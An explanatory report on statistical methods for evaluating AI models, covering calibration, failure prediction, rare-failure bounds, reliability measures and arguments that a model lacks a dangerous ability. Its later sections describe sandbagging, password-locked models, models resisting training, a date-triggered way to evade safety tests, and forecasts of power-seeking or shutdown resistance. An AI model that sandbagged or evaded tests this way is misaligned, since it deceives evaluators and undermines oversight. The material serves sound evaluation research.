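In late November 2026, the newsletter thezvi described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. The newsletter's author thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. One user he quotes said it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. The company Every, which tried Astra on its staff's own work, complained that it stopped too soon when asked to build complete programs.

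These are opinions from people who chose to share them, and some users found Astra's judgment good. The review's test results confirm the strengths better than the weakness. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's context management and 70.3% with the standard scaffold, but those games don't test whether a model understands a vague request.

The closest measurement in the review is evidence against the complaints but doesn't refute them. On the alignment part of a test called GDPx, Astra scored 37.6%, against 9.3% for the previous best model, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A model can ask permission and still misunderstand the job. To measure the weakness directly, an evaluator could collect ordinary requests that leave out details and have the people who made them judge the results. Rerunning the same tasks with the missing details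 added would show how many failures came from misreading the request.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts of whether an AI system will succeed at particular tasks can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the system succeeds, so that it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks given a 70% forecast. They discriminate well if the tasks the system succeeds at get higher forecasts than the tasks it fails.

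The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a forecaster makes these four predictions:

| Task | Forecast of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success |
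| B | 80% | Failure |
| C | 70% | Success |
| D | 30% | Failure |

There are four ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher forecast in every pair except C with B, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. The average forecast is 67.5% but only half the tasks succeeded, so the forecaster is overconfident.

If a system succeeds on half of its tasks, a forecaster who gives every task a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5, so the forecasts don't help in choosing between tasks. A forecaster who instead gives the successes 99% and the failures 98% has an AUROC of 1 but is badly overconfident.

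### Assessors

An assessor is a model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors from the demand scales described earlier, which rate a task on eighteen kinds of demand. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. On the second scale, the task's demand of 4 exceeds the model's ability of 2, so the prediction is failure.

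The assessors learned from past results how to combine the demands. Each of the 15 models had its own assessor, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest's inputs were a question's eighteen demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. The battery had 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
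|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks held out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From benchmarks held out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates among questions with similar forecasts. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions told successes from failures as well as the random forest did on familiar questions, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours of computing per model tested, compared with four seconds for the random forest.

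An AUROC of 0.75 is less useful than it may seem. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, and a user sets aside the tasks with the lowest forecast chance of success until half of the 20 failures are gone. If the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, the user also sets aside about 14 successes. The remaining 76 tasks include 10 failures, so the failure rate drops only from 20% to 13%.

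Discrimination on new benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. They expect wider training data to help, but the assessors have the least data to learn from on hard, unfamiliar tasks for the best models, which is where evaluators most need predictions.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

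An agent can work on a task for hours before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Several research teams have therefore built predictors that monitor the run and flag likely failure, with published AUROC values between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, asked whether such predictors detect failing runs or just hard tasks.

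Suppose an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every run of the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But its forecasts don't show which runs of either task will fail. All ten runs of a task have the same forecast, so its AUROC among them is 0.5.

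The researchers applied this comparison to large collections of repeated runs. The table shows results for 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by three Llama 3 models. A turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
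| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate on the task, without seeing the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A predictor that uses no information from the run gets the best overall score, because more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind that score are between runs on different tasks or by different models. In a second collection, 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder, discrimination between successful and failed runs of the same task was still at chance after 20 turns.

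Predictors built by other teams did no better early on. After the first step, one released system scored between 0.49 and 0.52 within a task. Probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, averaged about 0.51. The data make a strong early signal unlikely but can't exclude a weak one.

Runs by stronger models were also harder to predict. Across 17 models, discrimination within a task was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Weak agents may make visible blunders early, while the outcome of a strong agent's run may depend on a later decision. If so, no predictor could do well on strong agents' runs from the first few turns.

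Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested two uses of these forecasts by replaying recorded runs under a fixed computing budget. Choosing tasks by how likely they were to succeed and how much computing they would need solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent worked through them in order. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail brought no benefit. In one set of tasks, a monitor would have needed an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 within each task to be worth using after five turns.

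These comparisons cover only tasks that the same model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which made up 22% to 28% of the model–task pairs in the main collections. Most of the tasks were coding tasks, and nobody has tested the stopping rules in live use. Later warnings may work better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite another system that waits 20 steps before raising an alarm and reportedly saves about 15% to 20% of tokens.

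### Models' forecasts of their own success

A model could also predict its own failures. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) tested two ways of doing this, with encouraging results. In the first, models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. In the second, models were trained to estimate whether they knew the answer before proposing one. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The trained estimates partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

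Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose.

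In a second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row. It could accept a contract, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, or decline it. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, which means accepting every contract would bring no profit on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost nothing. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own forecasts of success, so their losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

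In the third experiment, ten models updated their forecasts after every tool call while working on SWE-bench Verified problems. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they progressed, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

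Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before giving its forecast. They also measured discrimination across different tasks, so a model could score well by identifying hard tasks, even if it couldn't detect when a particular run was going wrong. They had no human baseline, but they cite a study of trivia and drawings in which language models discriminated about as well as people or better.

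*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting which questions they would find difficult. Reasoning models scored 68.3% on this test and the others scored 68.7%, even though reasoning models answered more ordinary exam questions correctly (88.2% compared with 80.1%).

More reasoning may make failures harder to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's activations before it began to answer. Extended reasoning made the models more successful but the probes less accurate. The length of a model's reasoning also came to correlate more with how hard people found a question than with how likely the model was to fail it. An evaluator who treated long reasoning as a warning sign would therefore tend to flag questions that people find hard, and could miss questions that look easy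 but that the model gets wrong.

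## Measuring rare failures

An evaluator can measure how often runs fail even when nobody can predict which ones will. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed at least 99% of the time, and the number of runs needed to check such a high success rate rises steeply as failures become rarer.

### Why a 99% limit costs more to locate

To locate a limit, an evaluator has to detect how the success rate changes as tasks get harder. On GPT-5's fitted curve, doubling task length from the 50% horizon lowers success from 50% to 36%, while doubling it from the 99% horizon lowers success from 99% to about 98.3%. By a standard sample-size calculation, an evaluator would need about 200 runs at each length for a good chance of detecting the first drop and about 3,800 for the second.

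Rare failures are hard to measure because there are few of them to count. In 100 runs, a model that succeeds half the time fails about 50 times, while a model that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once. There is a 37% chance that the 99% model won't fail at all, in which case the evaluator can't tell it from a perfect model.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which that chance is 5%:

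(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 1% requires about 300 runs without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. If one run fails, the 1% bound requires about 475 runs in total. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding more after each failure until the bound is low enough weakens the 95% guarantee.

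A model can fail this test even if its failure rate is below 1%. A model that fails on average once in 200 runs has half the failure rate the bound allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The test can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run with ARC Prize's standard scaffold cost about $475 a game, and at that rate 300 games would cost more than $140,000.

The usual margin of error cannot replace the rule when every run succeeds, because it depends on the variation in the results and is therefore zero. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn that a margin of zero does not establish that the true success rate is 100%.

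### Repeated runs of a few tasks

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent samples of the work the evaluator cares about. Suppose the 300 flawless runs consist of ten tasks with 30 runs each. If the model always fails on one in ten tasks of this kind, there is a 35% chance that the ten tasks include none it fails on. In that case, more runs of the same ten tasks would not reveal the failures.

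In the worst case, where the model always solves or always fails any given task, the 300 runs amount to only ten observations. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26%, not 1%. (With so few observations, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*, which gives 30%.) For someone who will use the model only for those ten tasks, in equal numbers, the 1% bound still holds for the average failure rate, but the bound for any single task, with its 30 runs, is about 10%.

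When some runs do fail, the evaluator can account for related results with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The clustered version is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of runs and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs *i* and *j* from the same group, such as two runs of the same task. If runs in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

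Suppose a model always solves nine of the ten tasks and always fails the tenth, for an average of 90%. The ordinary calculation gives SE₀² = 0.9 × 0.1 / 300 = 0.0003, a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The sum over pairs adds 0.0087 to SE₀², which raises the standard error to 9.5 points, the same as for ten independent runs.

The correction also matters on real benchmarks. For Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test.

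Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct 7.3. They divide the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance = *V*/*M* + *W*/(*N* × *M*)

*M* is the number of tasks and *N* is the number of runs per task. *V* measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and *W* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the part of the variance that contains *W*, while extra tasks reduce both parts. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, four runs per task instead of one halve the variance, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs of each task, the evaluator therefore learns more from new tasks than from more runs.

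### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR's thousand or so runs per model are repeated runs of about 230 tasks of very different lengths. If only separate tasks count, the whole set is too small to establish a 1% bound on the failure rate at even one task length. The fitted curve can't establish that bound either, because its 99% point depends heavily on its assumed shape.

Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, and broken tasks would affect the result. METR says the horizon would also be much more sensitive to choices of method. These are good reasons not to publish a number, but Marcus points out that without data at 95% or 99% success, nobody knows whether the trend continues at those levels.

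### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators use two measures to summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. Pass@k is useful when a wrong result is harmless and easy to recognise, because the task can be retried. When an agent issues refunds or changes customers' records, users need to count on success every time, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

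For a set of tasks, the evaluator calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. For the earlier Model A, which always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%. For Model B, which solves every task half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Putting the models' shared average of 50% into the formulas instead would give Model B's figures for both models.

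The evaluator also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, 0.9⁸ again gives 43%, but this method tends to overestimate pass^k because raising the observed rate to the eighth power magnifies chance overestimates more than chance underestimates. Milletarì and Kundu recommend an unbiased estimate, which is the share of all possible sets of eight observed runs that contain no failure. With 18 successes in 20 runs, that is 35%.

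### Whether reliability keeps up with average success

Rabanser and colleagues, who found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, used twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and need similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
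| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them, all based on the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Their overall score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but hardly at all on GAIA, which involves open-ended web research and work with files. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same instructions were reworded. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA some of the most recent ones were worse than earlier models at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

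With only five runs per task, the study can't measure rare failures. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time. Five runs also make outcomes look more consistent than they are. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 20 runs for each of its 507 tasks. The tasks simulate office work such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and a program checks whether the agent left the records in the correct state.

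| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Astra's average success rate is slightly lower than that of its predecessor, Sol, but it solved more than twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Reliability can therefore improve a lot while average success stays flat or falls. Requiring 20 successes is strict, since an agent with a 95% chance of solving a task would succeed on all 20 attempts only 36% of the time. A language model simulates the customer or employee in these tests, so some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated person.

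Training can improve reliability directly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on tasks of this kind, which raised its average from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu analysed the results and found that the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once in 20 runs. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes. The observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, although many of the individual changes were small enough to be chance.

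The gap between average success and success on every run also depends on the tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks requiring long sequences of calls to other software, and ran each task five times. For the leading models, the share of tasks solved in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below average success. For GPT-5.4 mini, it was 26.3 points below. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones, but their study counts a task that a model always fails as perfectly consistent. Weak models had few such tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, where every model solved at least 85% of the tasks at least once.

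In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work beyond fixing reported bugs, the number of tasks models solved at least once in three attempts was two to three times the number they solved every time. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right in all three attempts. The paper reports that these failures recur across attempts, so they are not just bad luck. In such cases, the agent needs a better method more than greater consistency.

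In these studies, reliability lags clearly behind average success on open-ended tasks, but the lag is small on some structured ones, at least for the best models. The studies therefore don't support a general rule that reliability lags behind average success. None of them can establish 99% reliability on an individual task, because even 20 flawless runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

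### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A developer may test a model on 900 queries and then release it to answer 90,000. If the test produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate, which would still allow about 300 failures after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from such a test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

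Their method has three steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator can sample many answers to the same query or, for a specific answer, calculate its chance from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest chances and fit a line that relates each chance to the share of test queries that reach it.
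3. Extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to the riskiest query after release. For 100,000 queries, that is the top 1 in 100,000.

The line is straight only on a suitable scale. Jones and colleagues plot −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the chance of the behaviour, against the logarithm of the share of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record-breaking events, predicts a straight line at the high end under fairly general conditions. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor.

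The table gives an invented example with a factor of 0.75. For simplicity, it uses two points from a test of 1,000 queries instead of the ten highest chances.

| Riskiest query out of | −ln *p* | Chance of the behaviour, *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk and the share of queries whose individual risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

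The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. But the probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average difference between forecast and true probability was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest.

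The researchers also forecast whether some instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, on multiple-choice questions. For questions on which no test instruction had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability missed by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

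*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made similar forecasts with 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but they extrapolated much less far than a forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. If paraphrases of the same query were in both groups, the risks were easier to predict than they would be for new queries.

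*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes the different approach of training the agent so that a small sample of tasks gives a better forecast of its worst risks. That could make forecasts more trustworthy, but the risks could still be large.

All these forecasts assume that the queries in the test resemble the ones the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, so they tested the effect of more queries but not of different kinds of queries. Attackers change their methods when an attempt fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. The forecast can also miss a rare kind of query that is much riskier than anything in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on real queries while the model is in use, which would let a developer update the estimate as usage changes.

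## Showing that a model cannot do something

Developers sometimes justify releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. An inability argument must justify the step from "we did not observe the model doing this" to "the model cannot do this". A long series of failed attempts puts a statistical upper bound on the model's success rate, but only for attempts like those in the test. A misuser may have a better prompt, a better scaffold or a fine-tuned copy of the model.

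The argument needs four premises:

1. The tests cover the harmful task, so a model that could cause the harm would have done well on them.
2. The evaluators got at least as much out of the model as a misuser could.
3. The model did not hold back during the tests.
4. The gap between the test result and a dangerous level is wide enough to cover later improvement.

An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of four premises, on independent grounds, should be about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). The chance that the model is dangerous may be lower than the remaining 34%, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness fails.

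### Whether the tests cover the harm

Evaluators can rarely test a harm directly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a developer can use a proxy task instead. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a task that resembles the harmful work or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the chosen measure of risk.

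A proxy task gives the strongest evidence of inability when it is a necessary step toward the harm. A model that can't find flaws even in small programs probably can't break into a well-defended network by finding new flaws. It might still get in with a stolen password, so the evaluator also has to consider other routes. Failing a task that only resembles the harm is weaker evidence, because the model may fail for reasons that don't apply to the real task.

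A test can also cover too extreme a version of the harm. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI taking over AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence, which included a staff survey, did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before automating all of it, which could contribute to the same danger. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

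### Standing in for the misuser

A developer can't ask real attackers to try out its model, so it uses a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The inability argument requires the red team to be at least as capable as the people it represents. According to Redwood Research, checking this mostly means comparing labour and skills. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, but it would be a poor substitute for a well-funded intelligence service.

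The red team also has to deal with refusals, since someone misusing the model may find a way round them. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Relying on a single scaffold can also lead a red team to underestimate a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a red team that used only the standard scaffold would have missed much of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

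### Sandbagging and password-locked models

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging is harder to detect than a refusal because the evaluator sees only a plausible failure and may mistake it for a lack of ability.

To detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, Redwood Research suggests looking for scores below the trend set by earlier models, or for failures on tasks easier than others the model solves. Sandbagging on only a few tasks would stand out more, while ordinary training to improve the model would be more likely to remove sandbagging that affects many. But language models fail unevenly even without sandbagging, so an odd pattern of failures is weak evidence of it. And for an unusual ability, nobody may know what score to expect.

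To test whether elicitation can overcome sandbagging, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they know about. They can make one by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when the password is given.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used password-locked models, and a new variant designed to be harder to unlock, to compare several methods. They ranked as follows:

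1. Fine-tuning was the most dependable. On a code-writing task, it was the only method that recovered the ability hidden in the harder variant.
2. Prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but not in the harder variant on the code-writing task.
3. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions.

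Combining methods also helped. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts, largely recovered the hidden abilities of password-locked models.

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune the models they test. If they have only prompts and scaffolds, a low score on a coding test is poor evidence that the model isn't hiding an ability.

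Password-locked models are an imperfect substitute for models that really sandbag. Researchers trained them to underperform, and a model that began to sandbag without such training might do it through a different mechanism that responds differently to fine-tuning. Redwood Research thinks that tests on several very different kinds of locked model would largely answer this objection. A second limit, which is harder to remove, is that researchers can check only whether a method recovers performance they have already seen, so they can't base a test on an ability that no known method brings out.

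### When fine-tuning sets a bound

In the kind of fine-tuning Redwood Research discusses, the developer trains the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measures it on another. The result is a reasonable upper bound on what the model can do if three conditions hold:

- If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- Holding back earns a worse score in training.
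- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

The main reason for optimism is that not holding back is simple for a model to learn. Developers can remove refusals with very few examples, and the same may be true of sandbagging, but each of the conditions this depends on can fail.

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. One of the test tasks measures whether the model can collude with another AI system, and the model does badly on it. It may be holding back on that task alone, in which case the training never dealt with the problem. With thousands of tasks, a random split would probably put similar tasks in both sets, but developers seldom have that many.

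Making the training tasks more like the test tasks reduces this risk, but the training may teach the model a new skill. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to evade safety testing by behaving differently whenever the date 2024 appears in a prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that. Success after such training is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do beforehand. When a developer is trying to show inability, however, this error is safe because it overstates the model's original ability. If a model still fails after direct training on a task, that is better evidence of inability than failure under any prompt.

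The scoring condition depends on people being able to recognise or demonstrate good work. A model that learns by imitating human demonstrations may do worse than it would with its own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human testers did, so training them to work like the testers could make them less effective. Human graders also can't reward an answer whose quality they don't recognise. They can partly make up for this by taking longer, for example by spending a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes.

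Even with good scoring, training may not change the behaviour enough. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. Training may also fail to remove rare sandbagging. If a model holds back on one training task in 1,000, correcting this raises its average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training only weakly discourages it. That would matter if a single success on any of those tasks could be dangerous. Some abilities may be impossible to elicit through training. For instance, a model might be able to learn from experience over a month-long job, even though its developer has no practical way to train it on jobs of that length.

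A sufficiently capable model might also resist the training itself, as models that Jang and colleagues built for the purpose did.

Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question. When it wrote its essay, it judged that current models were not capable of targeted sandbagging, but a developer can't assume the same of much stronger models.

### Leaving a margin

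A test result shows what the model could do with the methods available at the time. The margin between that result and the dangerous level has to be large enough to cover any elicitation gap and later improvements in prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

The margin needed for later improvement depends on whether the developer can act on a later test. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can rerun the tests as methods improve, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if necessary. Suppose that each year, better scaffolds double the length of task a particular model can complete. The margin then has to be a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two) if the developer tests every six months, and a factor of four if it tests every two years.

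Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model if a later test gives a worrying result. The margin therefore has to cover every improvement that anyone might make. Redwood Research doubts that a red team could represent the entire machine learning research community, so the developer would have to forecast those improvements.

### A trial that found no significant difference

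Researchers can measure whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, instead of testing the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks. One group had help from AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a set of core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

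With only nine successes in total, the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that the AI models didn't help. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rate runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, and the upper end would nearly double the rate. If AI had truly doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would have required more than 600 participants.

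The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Small gains on single tasks can also compound. If a project had three independent steps, a 1.4-fold gain on each would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely.

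To argue that a model can't do something, the developer should decide in advance how much help would be dangerous and then show that the whole interval lies below that level. This trial provides some reassurance about the models and people it tested if the concern is a tenfold increase in success at a typical task, but none if the concern is a doubling, because the interval includes that. The models are well over a year old and the participants were novices, so the trial can't show whether a current model would help someone with laboratory training.

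### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Developers often have to decide on safeguards before they can establish whether a model has a capability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability levels that call for stronger protections, including High and, above it, Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a model at launch.

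On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

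"Cannot rule out" meant that OpenAI could not show that Astra lacked the ability, which is a weaker claim than saying Astra had it. Acting on the weaker claim risks restricting a model that turns out to be harmless. Waiting for proof of ability would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls for several more weeks. In September, OpenAI went further and accepted that Astra belonged at the Critical level. The case for releasing it then depended on access limits and refusals, which need separate tests.

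### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in a version it kept private. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

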